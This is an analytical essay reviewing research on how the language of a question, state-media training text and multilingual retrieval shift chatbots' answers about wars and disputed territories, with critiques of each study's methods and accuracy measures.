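The blog flyingpenguin objects that the paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda apply equally to American national myths in English sources. English is not neutral, and a more favorable answer in Chinese could in principle be closer to the truth. The checks with Spanish and Chinese show that the pattern doesn't depend on English, but not which language gives the more accurate answer, because none of the tests had an answer key.

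### From favorable answers to accurate ones

The main obstacle to applying this research to wars is that its questions, such as "Is Vladimir Putin a good leader?" and "Are Russian national elections fair and just?", have no answer key. None asked who shelled a town or how many people died. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda", which goes further than the evidence. A more favorable description of a government is a warning sign, but the scoring doesn't distinguish kinder adjectives from false denials.

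The paper's closest evidence on foreign wars comes from its Chinese-English comparison. For several models, answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favorable in Chinese than in English 53.5% to 77.8% of the time. There was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. This suggests that we can't assume Chinese text gives a neutral outside view of Russia's war in Ukraine. But the questions about Russian leaders covered Lenin, Stalin, Khrushchev and Yeltsin as well as Putin, and a more favorable answer about Khrushchev isn't evidence of how a model would describe a missile strike on Kharkiv.

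It is also unclear whether Chinese scripted news causes commercial models' more favorable answers about Russia. In the Llama experiment, training on that news changed answers about other countries much less than answers about China. The commercial models' answers could instead reflect other Chinese text, later training, or the much larger volume of text they learned from.

The cross-country study leaves out most of the languages of the main current wars. It includes Ukraine and Israel but not Russian or Arabic, which people speak in many countries. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to influence models most when they publish a lot, repeat the same phrases, and use a language that has little training text and is spoken mainly in one country. Russian state media publish a lot and perhaps repeat the same phrases. But models can also train on a great deal of other Russian text, some of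 it from speakers outside Russia, so the effect could be weaker than in Turkmen.

In a smaller test in the paper's supplement, the researchers could check the models' answers against official vaccination schedules, and the results give some support to the opposite side of the debate. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. For doses where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models still gave the American schedule 51% to 69% of the time. But the more a language was concentrated in a single country, the more likely they were to give that country's official schedule.

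Here, government text in the local language made answers more accurate. But models can pick up a defense ministry's false denial in the same way they pick up a health ministry's correct advice. Adding a language gives the institutions of countries that use it more influence over the answers, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether those institutions are telling the truth about the subject.

### Would forcing the answers to agree help?

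A developer could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers, or by training the model to give the same answer in every language. Waight and colleagues argue that this would hide the influence of state media without removing it. Suppose a model rates governments from 0 to 100, and state text raises its rating of one government from 50 to 70 in Chinese and from 50 to 55 in English. If the developer makes both answers 55, they match, but both are still five points too high. Outside researchers would also lose the comparison that revealed the problem.

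Calling the gap only a symptom goes slightly too far, however, because people asking in Chinese do get a less slanted answer than before in this example. The benefit depends on English being the less distorted language. Where the English text is worse, the same fix would give everyone the worse answer. With vaccines, for example, it could give parents in Iceland the American schedule.

### Filtering and rebalancing the training text

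Blocking state media sites, the simplest remedy, may achieve little, because about seven in eight of the matched Chinese documents were not on any known government or news site. Searching for the scripted wording would find them, and deleting every match would remove only 1.64% of Chinese documents. But it would remove up to 24% of the documents on some political subjects, including any that quoted a scripted article at length to criticize it. A developer would also first need a collection of scripted articles to search for, and researchers took years to assemble one for China.

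The random web pages in the Llama experiment included none that shared much wording with state-coordinated text. Training on them still made the model more favorable to China, but less so than training on scripted articles did. This suggests that such a filter would probably reduce the tilt without eliminating it. The remaining tilt could come from ordinary national sentiment, censorship, or state influence that the filter missed.

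Tilde, the Latvian company that blocked sanctioned and blacklisted sites, still found a lot of pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian text afterward, according to *TildeOpen LLM*. Its developers then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of Russian documents. They reasoned that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so what remains online in Russian on these subjects disproportionately reflects the government's view.

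Filtering out Russian text about war is a poor way to prepare a model to judge the war, though it may be a sensible precaution for a general-purpose Latvian model. Such a filter will tend to discard Mediazona's lists of dead soldiers along with the defense ministry's briefings. The developers admit that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums, and that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They haven't tested it for political bias. Training a second version without the filter for comparison would have cost too much, so the filter's effect is unknown.

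A less drastic option is to rebalance the training data across languages. Tilde repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times so that large languages wouldn't dominate. But doing the same for Belarusian would repeat the state broadcaster's articles as often as everyone else's, so the state-controlled share of Belarusian text would stay the same.

A developer could repeat only independent reporting in the training data, but there may not be enough of it. Repeating the non-English pages from Ukraine's independent public media 2.5 times would produce the equivalent of about 640,000 pages, but Russian state media would still have nearly ten times as many. To close the gap, the developer would also have to discard most of the Russian state media pages, including accurate reports.

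Nobody seems to have published an experiment that would show which of these remedies works. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on three versions of the same data: one with state media, one without it, and one with extra independent reporting. They would then ask each model about wartime events that investigators have already established. They would need to record omissions as well as errors, because a model trained without state media might repeat fewer false denials but also leave out more of what happened.

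## Do answers about wars change with the language of the question?

Nobody has yet run that training experiment, but many researchers have run a cheaper one in which they ask a finished model about a war in two or more languages and compare the answers. American models describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English, so their answers about wars may well differ too. To judge accuracy, we also need to know whether one of the differing answers is wrong. Questions about leaders and governments couldn't show that, but some of the tests about wars can because they have an answer key.

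### Airstrikes in Hebrew and Arabic

One of the first tests was *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They took the strikes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which logs violent events by day and place, and asked about each one 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

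The estimates averaged 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The researchers divided each difference by the average of the two estimates, which makes the gap look slightly larger than dividing by the higher estimate would. If GPT-3.5 gives 117 deaths in Arabic and 83 in Hebrew, their formula yields (117 − 83) / 100 = 34%, although 83 is 29% below 117.

GPT-3.5 also denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, about seven times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. In Turkish, it often answered a question about a Turkish airstrike with the story of 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants killed in a cave. Counting all these answers as zero deaths raises the average gap to more than 50%.

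Steinert and Kazenwadel also looked up Arabic news reports from the days after the Israeli strikes and found death tolls that roughly matched UCDP's. GPT-3.5's estimates were well above those tolls in both Hebrew and Arabic, so when the model gave a number at all, the lower Hebrew one was closer to the best available count on average. The model had apparently given smaller strikes the tolls of famous attacks or running totals for a whole war. The deadliest attacks probably get the most coverage in the victims' language, which would explain why the Arabic numbers were more inflated.

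The denials are a different kind of error, and arguably a worse one. They may result from a lack of coverage in the attacker's press. The researchers could find a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, and it listed one death where UCDP lists five.

Asking in both languages would not have corrected GPT-3.5's death tolls, because the model was confusing one attack with another. Its figures in the two languages were usually both too high. When two enemies publish rival figures, by contrast, the true toll often lies between them, as it probably does between Arland's 60 deaths and Belland's 150.

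A smaller check with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, found the same pattern. Both models are obsolete, and many current chatbots can look up a strike instead of recalling it, so the 34% figure is mainly of historical interest.

### Disputed territories in 49 languages

BorderLines, the set of questions about 251 disputed territories, dates from the same period. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to pick one claimant each time. To measure tilt, they took the territories with a single known controller and compared two percentages. C is how often the model named the controller when they asked in the controller's own language, and N is how often it did so in the languages of the other claimants:

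tilt = (C − N) / N

For GPT-4, C was 76.9% and N was 63.2%, so the tilt was 13.7 / 63.2, or about 22%. A model whose answers didn't depend on the language would score zero. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper cut the tilt to about 10%, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using raised it to about 34%.

Results for individual disputes are less consistent than the averages. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper removed a contradiction between languages in one dispute but created one in another. On Crimea, it chose Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian without the instruction, and Ukraine in both languages with it. On the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most governments regard as Syrian, it chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic without the instruction. With it, GPT-4 still chose Israel in Hebrew but switched to Syria in Arabic.

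The scoring also makes some answers look further apart than they were. In Russian, GPT-4 added that other countries recognize Crimea as Ukrainian, and in Ukrainian it added that the annexation was illegal. Readers of either answer would have learned that Russia's claim lacks international acceptance, but the test records only that one answer was "Russia" and the other "Ukraine".

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

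*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the largest test so far and uses much newer models. It contains ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement in each pair. In one pair, one statement bases a legitimate claim to Crimea on Russia's historical ties, and the other bases it on Ukraine's internationally recognized borders. In September 2026, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated their agreement with all 20 statements ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 answers.

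The score for a language is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones:

balance = agreement with pro-Russian side − agreement with pro-Ukrainian side

A model that gives the pro-Russian statements 20 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 70 has a balance of −50. The balance was negative in all 112 languages, which means the models leaned toward Ukraine in all of them, but by very different amounts.

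| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian comes mostly from how strongly the models side with Ukraine in Ukrainian, although Russian propaganda in the training data could produce a similar gap. Chupilkin also gave each country a score by averaging its official languages, and the mean across 197 countries and territories was −47.92. Russian is about three points from that mean, while Ukrainian is more than 22 points from it. Mandarin leaned slightly more toward Russia than Russian did. The strong support for Ukraine in Ukrainian would be expected if most people who write about the war in that language support their own country.

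The country scores also correlate with political divisions. In the next table, a correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two measures, and 0 would mean none. The last column treats countries with the same official languages as one data point, since 20 Spanish-speaking countries don't provide 20 independent tests of Spanish.

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation | Same-language countries averaged |
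|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favorable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 | 0.644 |
| Failure to back Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–23 | 183 | 0.384 | 0.448 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the donor's GDP | 41 | −0.707 | −0.724 |

The models lean less toward Ukraine in the languages of countries where the public likes Russia more, and lean more toward it where the government has given Ukraine more aid. The language scores account for about 32% of the variation in public opinion, 15% in UN votes and 50% in aid. The three models ranked the countries in broadly similar orders, and dropping any one pair of statements barely changed the result.

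The estimates are less precise than they look. Chupilkin gives a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.62 for the correlation with public opinion, but that interval reflects only the choice of topics and the randomness of the answers, and treats the 35 countries as fixed. The standard formula for a correlation across 35 countries gives a much wider interval, about 0.29 to 0.76.

### Sympathy for Russia or poor Sango?

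A model that only partly understands a statement will probably rate it near the middle of the scale. If it does this with both sides' statements, its balance moves toward zero, which looks like a shift toward Russia in a study where the ratings in every language favor Ukraine.

The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score of any country, −38.25, and Chupilkin points out that Russian military contractors have supported its armed forces. Its official languages are French and Sango. If the country's score is the average of the two, French must have scored about −49, which is close to the worldwide mean, so the unusual result comes from Sango, a language with very little text online. If the models held the same views in Sango as in French, but understood only 56% of the statements and rated both sides equally on the rest, their balance would be 0.56 × −49, or about −27, which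 is Sango's actual score. Poor comprehension could therefore explain the result without any pro-Russian text in Sango.

Researchers could test this by asking the same models, in the same languages, an equally one-sided question unrelated to Russia, such as whether smoking causes cancer. If the answers in Sango moved toward the middle on that question too, poor comprehension would be the likelier explanation. The paper reports no such control. Its translations are another weakness, because software produced and checked them, and nobody independently confirmed that the statements mean the same thing in all 112 languages.

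Poor comprehension can't explain all of the differences, though. Current models read Russian, Mandarin and Swedish very well, yet their answers still differ between those languages. The correlation is also strongest for aid, where most of the 41 donors are fairly rich countries whose languages have plenty of text online. So language probably affects the answers, but the ranking at the Russia-leaning end is unreliable.

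Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have shaped the models' training data, but says the study didn't trace any narrative through it. Ordinary public opinion would produce much the same correlations. If Swedes dislike Russia more than Algerians do, they will write less favorably about it, whether or not any government is trying to influence them.

### Pro-China falsehoods in Mandarin and English

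Unlike agreement scores, NewsGuard's tests of false claims can show which language gives the more accurate answer, at least for the claims it picks. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report a test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. Five claims were about Taiwan and five were about the West, including some about the war in Iran. The testers asked one neutral and one leading question about each claim, in English and in Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of the Mandarin answers and 24% of the English ones.

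For example, when the testers asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Mistral's chatbot replied in English that it had found no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited Xinhua.

There were 11 × 10 × 2 = 220 answers in each language, so the percentages correspond to about 73 false answers in Mandarin and 53 in English. The gap is about 20 answers. Each claim accounts for 22 answers per language, so one or two stories that happened to be much more prominent in Mandarin could produce most of it. The gap did appear in both halves of the test, at 38% against 33% for Taiwan and 25% against 15% for the West, so at least two claims must have contributed. (Those two Mandarin figures average 31.5%, so either they or the 33% must be slightly off.)

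Each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language. Meta AI failed on two answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%), while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Testing another ten claims could easily reorder the chatbots, so the comparison between languages is more useful than the ranking, though the comparison also rests on only ten stories.

Because all ten falsehoods favored China, the test also can't show that Mandarin answers are less accurate in general. False stories that hurt China circulate in English too. In September 2022, a baseless rumor that Xi Jinping was under house arrest spread widely on English-language social media. A balanced test would include such stories, and the gap between the languages might shrink or reverse.

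NewsGuard sells reliability data to companies, including AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in chatbots looking unreliable. It took the ten claims from its proprietary database, and outsiders can't check whether they were typical. The chatbots did give wrong answers, but these are reasons not to treat 33% as the rate at which Mandarin speakers get false information.

Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to sources, and some of their evidence supports this. The Mandarin answers cited the Chinese edition of Russia's Sputnik nine times, and the English answers never cited Sputnik. But a cited page isn't always in the same language as the question. Copilot's support for the petition story came from an English-language site, AmigoNews, which a French government agency has linked to employees of Chinese state media.

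They also counted stock propaganda phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and found them in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones. Few other tests measure framing separately from false claims. But the count is crude, since an answer could quote Beijing's position to explain it.

### Bucha, Tehran and a letter to Zelensky

Three smaller tests suggest different reasons why answers change with the language.

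Policy Genome, a project run by the Ukrainian policy specialist Ihor Samokhodskyi, asked six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, including whether Ukraine had staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers. Alice, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot, endorsed propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English.

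Samokhodskyi also recorded a video of Alice writing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The model evidently could answer correctly, but something Yandex had added on top of it removed the answer.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok got 86% to 95% of the answers right and never endorsed the propaganda outright. Most of their failures came from treating a documented fact as a matter of opinion. One answer was that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective", which Samokhodskyi counts as false balance. Who invaded whom is a matter of record, but "provoked" also invites a judgment about blame, so a more precise question would have been a better test.

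The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in English and Persian in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Iran went to war. For *Lost in Translation*, ADL researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about the war and antisemitism, ten times each in both languages. ADL reports 800 answers, although that design should give 640. The researchers read the answers closely for recurring differences instead of scoring them as right or wrong.

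Some differences were about interpretation. When asked in English, Gemini said a Persian insult that translates as "Jewlike" was antisemitic, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. The ADL admits that it applied a Western framework and that the word is a common, though derogatory, adjective in Persian.

Other differences were plain errors. When ADL asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war with Iran, Gemini's English answers described the war and its American casualties, while its Persian answers discussed what might happen if a war broke out. The researchers collected nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. This suggests that ChatGPT was searching the web in English but often not in Persian. If so, Persian speakers were getting outdated information rather than propaganda.

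The third test held the source constant. In the February 2026 version of *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026), who works at Microsoft, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 open letter and asked for an analysis once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. In the letter, Ukrainian civil society groups warned the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, not to cross a list of "red lines". The Russian answer called the signatories a "quasi-elite" that replaces the people's mandate with ideological supervision, while the Ukrainian answer described them as a professional, pro-Western civic elite that restrains those in power from below.

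The two answers largely agreed on what the letter said, who had signed it and whom it addressed. They differed in how they judged it, and Smirnov doesn't claim that either is the neutral reading. Since the document was the same, different search results can't explain the contrast. But chatbots vary their wording every time, and with only one conversation per language, nobody can tell how much of the contrast would also have appeared between two conversations in Russian. ChatGPT also translated the letter before analyzing it, so a slanted translation might have influenced the analysis.

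### A test that found little effect

Unlike some other studies, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) reports "only marginal differences" between results in English, Russian, French and Chinese. The researchers gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, from the Opium Wars to recent trade sanctions, and two opposing national accounts of each. The models had to choose one account, call both equally correct or call both misleading.

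Their detailed results are less clear-cut. The next table converts the published percentages for the 14 events involving the United States and China into event counts.

| Model | Chose the American account, in English / in Chinese | Chose the Chinese account, in English / in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11 / 8 | 3 / 6 |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 10 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 4 / 7 | 3 / 3 |
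| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 4 / 6 | 3 / 4 |
| All four | 29 / 28 | 11 / 16 |

GPT-4o-mini moved toward the Chinese account when questioned in Chinese, but Qwen, the Chinese model, chose the American account more often in Chinese than in English. Across all four models, the American account was chosen one fewer time in Chinese than in English, and the Chinese account five more times. "Marginal" fairly describes the average, though not every model, and 14 events are too few to rule out a moderate tilt.

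Changing the language of the question affected GPT-4o-mini's answers far less than telling it whose side to take. When Salnikov and colleagues told the model in English to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account for 13 of the 14 events, which shows that the test could detect a large shift.

A later study suggests the opposite. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, seven of which involved two sides with different languages. Two models couldn't handle the translated questions. For the other seven, the answer reversed between the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini, for example, backed Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish in their dispute over Aegean islands.

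Translating the question changed these seven models' positions about as often as adding a one-sentence argument for the other side did (30 times versus 27). But none of them changed its position on who was justified in the war in Ukraine. On Crimea, only DeepSeek changed its answer under any of the methods the researchers tried.

### Why the tests disagree

That stability on Ukraine is consistent with Chupilkin's 25-point gap. Answers in every language in Chupilkin's study favored Ukraine, so a model forced to pick one side would pick Ukraine in all of them. Forced choices miss any shift that doesn't cross the midpoint. If a model always picks the side it favors, and is 95% inclined toward Ukraine in one language and 60% in another, a forced choice shows no difference, while a scale shows a 35-point gap. If the inclinations are 52% and 48%, a forced choice shows a complete reversal, while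 a scale shows a gap of four points. The Aegean islands may be an example of the second case, because models have less reason to favor either side there than in an open invasion.

How much the model has to supply from memory also matters. Salnikov and colleagues put both accounts in the question, so the model only had to compare two texts. Steinert and Kazenwadel gave it a date and a place and asked for a number, which depends much more on what the model learned in each language. Smirnov also supplied the text and still found a contrast, but in long answers, where a model has more room to choose loaded words than when it picks option 1 or 2.

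Web search can also make answers differ by language, because a chatbot may find different documents in Mandarin than in English, and may not search at all in Persian. Tests that question models directly, without a search tool, mostly measure the effects of training. NewsGuard and ADL tested the finished products, so their results reflect training, search and any rules the company has added. Testing finished products is a good way to find out what answers users get, but it makes it hard to tell which of these factors caused them.

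Finally, translation can change a question's meaning. One of Alali and colleagues' questions asks in English and Ukrainian which side is justified in the war, but the Russian version, produced by translation software, asks roughly which side "came forward" in it. A different answer in Russian wouldn't show whether a model is biased. The researchers used three wordings for each question, which limits the damage from a single bad translation. But *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison of five models in three languages, warns that even a careful design can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of the particular questionnaire. It therefore advises against attributing differences between languages purely to language itself.

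### Which differences are errors

Different answers in different languages are evidence of error only if the question has a known correct answer. The audits divide fairly cleanly into those that use such questions and those that don't.

| Audit | What the answers can be checked against | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steinert and Kazenwadel | UCDP counts and news reports | Error in both languages, of different kinds |
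| Lin and Blachez | Evidence against ten false claims | Error in both languages, more often in Mandarin |
| Samokhodskyi | The record on seven propaganda claims | Error in Russian by DeepSeek and Alice |
| ADL | The fact that a war was under way | Error in some Persian answers, otherwise difference |
| Li and colleagues | A list of who controls each territory | Difference, since control doesn't settle ownership |
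| Chupilkin | Nothing | Difference |
| Alali and colleagues | Nothing | Difference |
| Smirnov | The text of the letter | Difference in judgment, with few differences of fact |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Nothing | Little difference |

Chupilkin's study is the largest, but it is among the least informative about accuracy. Its results give good reason to think that Ukrainian and Russian speakers get different assessments of the war from the same model, but they don't show which assessment is better. A model that agreed completely with every pro-Ukrainian statement and not at all with any pro-Russian one would get the most negative score possible, and it would be overconfident on several points, such as the claim that Western weapons have done more to bring a lasting peace closer than to prolong the war.

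In the three tests that report errors and include English, answers in English were generally more accurate than those in Mandarin, Russian or Persian. That supports the worry about propaganda, but the testers mostly chose falsehoods spread by Chinese or Russian outlets, or a subject on which far more material exists in English. None of them tested false claims that originated with an English-speaking government. In the one test without English, the language that produced more accurate death tolls also produced more denials.

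The errors also don't show that training on more languages makes a model worse. A chatbot that gives false answers in Mandarin might give worse answers in English without Chinese training data, since some of its information about Taiwan may come from independent Taiwanese newspapers.

Comparing answers across languages can also miss a bias that is the same in every language. In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) used only neutral English statements about events in the war in Ukraine and measured whether each model's output was closer in meaning to Russian-oriented or Ukrainian-oriented news and Telegram posts. Each model had its own lean, which persisted when the researchers changed the prompt. Standard measures of factual accuracy didn't detect it.

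## Does retrieving sources in several languages improve the answer?

A more direct test keeps the model the same and changes what it reads before answering. Two experiments led by the same researcher have done this for disputed territories. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported a second version that used articles from their state media collection.

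Both experiments use the BorderLines questions. Retrieval software turns the question and each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model reads these documents and has to choose one claimant, so it can't answer "both" or "neither".

The next table shows what the model reads when someone asks in Arabic about Ceuta, the Spanish-governed city that Morocco claims.

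| Retrieval | Wikipedia experiment | State media experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| In-language | Arabic Wikipedia | Moroccan outlets |
| Pooled | Arabic, Spanish and English Wikipedia | Moroccan and Spanish outlets |

The state media experiment ran each kind of retrieval twice, once with the outlets' English articles, which mostly target foreigners, and once with their articles in other languages.

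### Scoring the answers on Ceuta

The researchers calculated three scores:

factual agreement = share of English answers that match the reference list

consistency = matching pairs of answers / all pairs of answers

tilt = (C − N) / N

As before, C covers questions in the controlling country's language and N covers those in the other claimants' languages.

In the original Ceuta example, the model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English and "Morocco" in Arabic. The English answer matches the Wikipedia list of controlling countries, so factual agreement is 100%. Only one of the three pairs of answers matches, Spanish and English, so consistency is 1/3, or 33%. Tilt can't be calculated for Ceuta alone, because C is 100% and N is 0%, and the formula divides by N. The researchers therefore average C and N over all the territories first. If there were one other territory, and the model named its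 controller in every language, C would average 100%, N would average 50%, and the tilt would be (100 − 50) / 50 = 100%.

The model gets the maximum score for factual agreement on Ceuta, even though its answer in Arabic is different, because the score counts only the English answer.

### Wikipedia in one language or several

In the Wikipedia experiment, pooled retrieval helped Command-R the most. The Canadian company Cohere trained this model specifically to use retrieved documents. Its consistency rose from 64.2% without retrieval to 74.3% with in-language retrieval and 78.7% with pooled retrieval, while its tilt fell from 28.7% to 12.2% and 5.9%. Pooling also cut GPT-4o-mini's tilt from 23.6% to 0.9%.

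In-language retrieval lowered the consistency of GPT-4o's answers from 79.9% to 77.2%, and of GPT-4o-mini's from 78.6% to 71.7%. Different people write each language edition of Wikipedia, so editions can differ in emphasis despite the site's neutrality policy, and a model that reads only one edition picks up that edition's emphasis.

Factual agreement rose with both kinds of retrieval in all four main models. It was slightly higher with in-language than with pooled retrieval in three of them, but the differences were within the margin of error. This comparison is weak evidence about whether extra languages improve accuracy, because the score covers only English questions. For those questions, in-language retrieval used only English Wikipedia, and about 94% of the passages in the pooled setting came from there too.

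The detailed results provide a better test, because C and N measure agreement with the same reference list in the claimants' languages. Each cell in the next table gives C, then N. The figures differ slightly from the averages above, which come from ten runs.

| Model | No retrieval | In-language | Pooled | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4 / 67.7 | 81.3 / 72.3 | 78.1 / 76.2 | 82.6 / 74.5 |
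| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4 / 63.8 | 71.6 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 72.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.9 / 58.2 | 75.5 / 60.6 | 72.9 / 64.5 | 71.6 / 68.4 |
| Command-R | 80.0 / 61.0 | 74.8 / 66.3 | 76.8 / 72.3 | 76.8 / 66.3 |

If we average the two numbers in each cell, pooled retrieval beats no retrieval by two to five points. It also beats in-language retrieval for every model, by four points for Command-R but by less than one point (about one territory) for GPT-4o and Llama. Most of the gain is in N, where people ask in the language of a country that doesn't control the territory.

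But three of the four models did even better when they read only English Wikipedia. The benefit of pooling may come largely from adding English articles, which are longer and more numerous, rather than from including every side. English Wikipedia may also agree more often with a list that comes from Wikipedia.

In one variant, the researchers gave the models passages in a different language from the question, such as Arabic passages for a Spanish question about Ceuta. Llama's C was then 63.7% and its N was 70.0%, for a tilt of −9%. GPT-4o-mini's tilt also became negative, at −4.5%. Both models leaned away from the side whose language the user was writing in, which is hard to explain unless they were following the documents.

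### The same test with state media

When the sources were state media, pooled retrieval again produced more consistent and less tilted answers than in-language retrieval, for every model and whether or not the articles were in English. But it also had the lowest factual agreement, particularly when the articles were in the claimants' own languages.

The experiment combined four models, two kinds of article and two kinds of retrieval, for 16 settings. Compared with no retrieval, factual agreement fell in eight settings, hardly changed in six and rose in two. With Wikipedia, factual agreement had risen in seven of eight settings and hardly changed in the other. Li and colleagues plot most scores without listing them, so it is hard to tell how large the drops were.

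The largest tilt came from in-language retrieval of English articles. It exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, so these models named the controlling country more than twice as often in that country's language as in the other claimants' languages. Someone who asked in Arabic and got Moroccan articles in English received a more one-sided answer, on average, than someone who got Moroccan articles in Arabic.

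The researchers suggest that the English articles present the government's case more forcefully and that models accept claims more readily in English, but they didn't measure either effect. Translating the English articles into Arabic and the Arabic ones into English would separate the two effects. If the originally English articles still had the stronger effect after translation, their content would be the cause.

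Some independent evidence suggests that models handle English documents differently. In a test reported in *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models had to cite the relevant one of several documents. They were generally more accurate when the relevant document was in English and an irrelevant one was in another language, and less accurate when the languages were reversed.

### Why pooling can make answers fairer and less accurate

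The two experiments are compatible. In-language retrieval bases each user's answer on their own side's documents, while pooled retrieval bases everyone's answers on much the same documents. Pooling therefore makes the answers more alike, even if the documents are poor.

Pooling sources from several languages narrows the gap between answers given in different languages, but the accuracy of those answers depends on the sources. Suppose a model answers questions about 100 territories, each with two claimants. When it retrieves sources only in the language of the question, it correctly names the controlling country for 90 territories when asked in that country's language and for 40 when asked in the rival's. The tilt is (90 − 40) / 40 = 125%, and 65% of the answers are right. With pooled retrieval from poor sources, the numbers might be 61 and 59, which reduces the tilt to about 3% but leaves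 only 60% of the answers right. With better sources, they might be 81 and 79, so the tilt would be almost the same but 80% of the answers would be right.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but the experiments don't prove it. Wikipedia had an advantage because the answer key also comes from Wikipedia. A fairer comparison would use an answer key from another source.

The key also records who controls a territory, which isn't always what a good answer would emphasize. When GPT-4o-mini was given Wikipedia passages, its answer to which country Crimea belongs to changed from Russia to Ukraine in all three languages. A key based on control would count that change as a mistake, though most governments would call it a correction. Some of the drop in agreement in the state media experiment could likewise come from models switching to a claim with a good legal basis.

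Another possibility is that the state media articles confused the models without persuading them. Even in the Wikipedia experiment, GPT-4o classified only 21.5% of the retrieved passages as dealing with who owns the territory. For the Yalu River islands that China and North Korea have disputed, most passages were irrelevant and the rest were neutral, yet GPT-4o-mini still switched its answer from China to North Korea when asked in English. State outlets may have published very little about many small islands and border villages, in which case the search would return even more irrelevant articles.

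The state media experiment also used a narrower pool of sources than an advocate of wide reading would choose. The pool included a claimant's independent public broadcaster where one existed, but no private newspapers, exile media or human rights investigators. The experiment therefore shows only what happens when a model reads the claimants' state media, not everything relevant in their languages.

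All the models in both experiments date from 2024, and Li and colleagues leave newer ones to later work. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with a 2026 model. Chupilkin tested current models on the war in Ukraine, but gave them statements to rate without any documents. Newer models may be better at recognizing a state outlet or ignoring an irrelevant article, so these effects could now be much larger or smaller.

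### Ten search results, seven in the user's language

Pooled retrieval works only if the search returns documents in several languages. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024) tested this with English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi documents about an invented war and an invented festival, so the models couldn't have learned about either event in training. In the war documents, one side accused a branch of the ruling family of "accumulating too much power", and the other said that the main family had strayed from the path of righteousness.

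On average, 68% of the top ten results were in the language of the question. Software that ignored language would have averaged about 20%, since there were five languages to choose from. This preference was the same whether the question about the war was neutral or loaded.

The models also favored accounts in the user's language, and rarely presented both sides even when retrieval supplied them. When Sharma and colleagues gave models two conflicting accounts in different languages, 42% of the answers followed the account in the user's language, about 30% followed the other, and only 8.6% used both. The rest matched neither.

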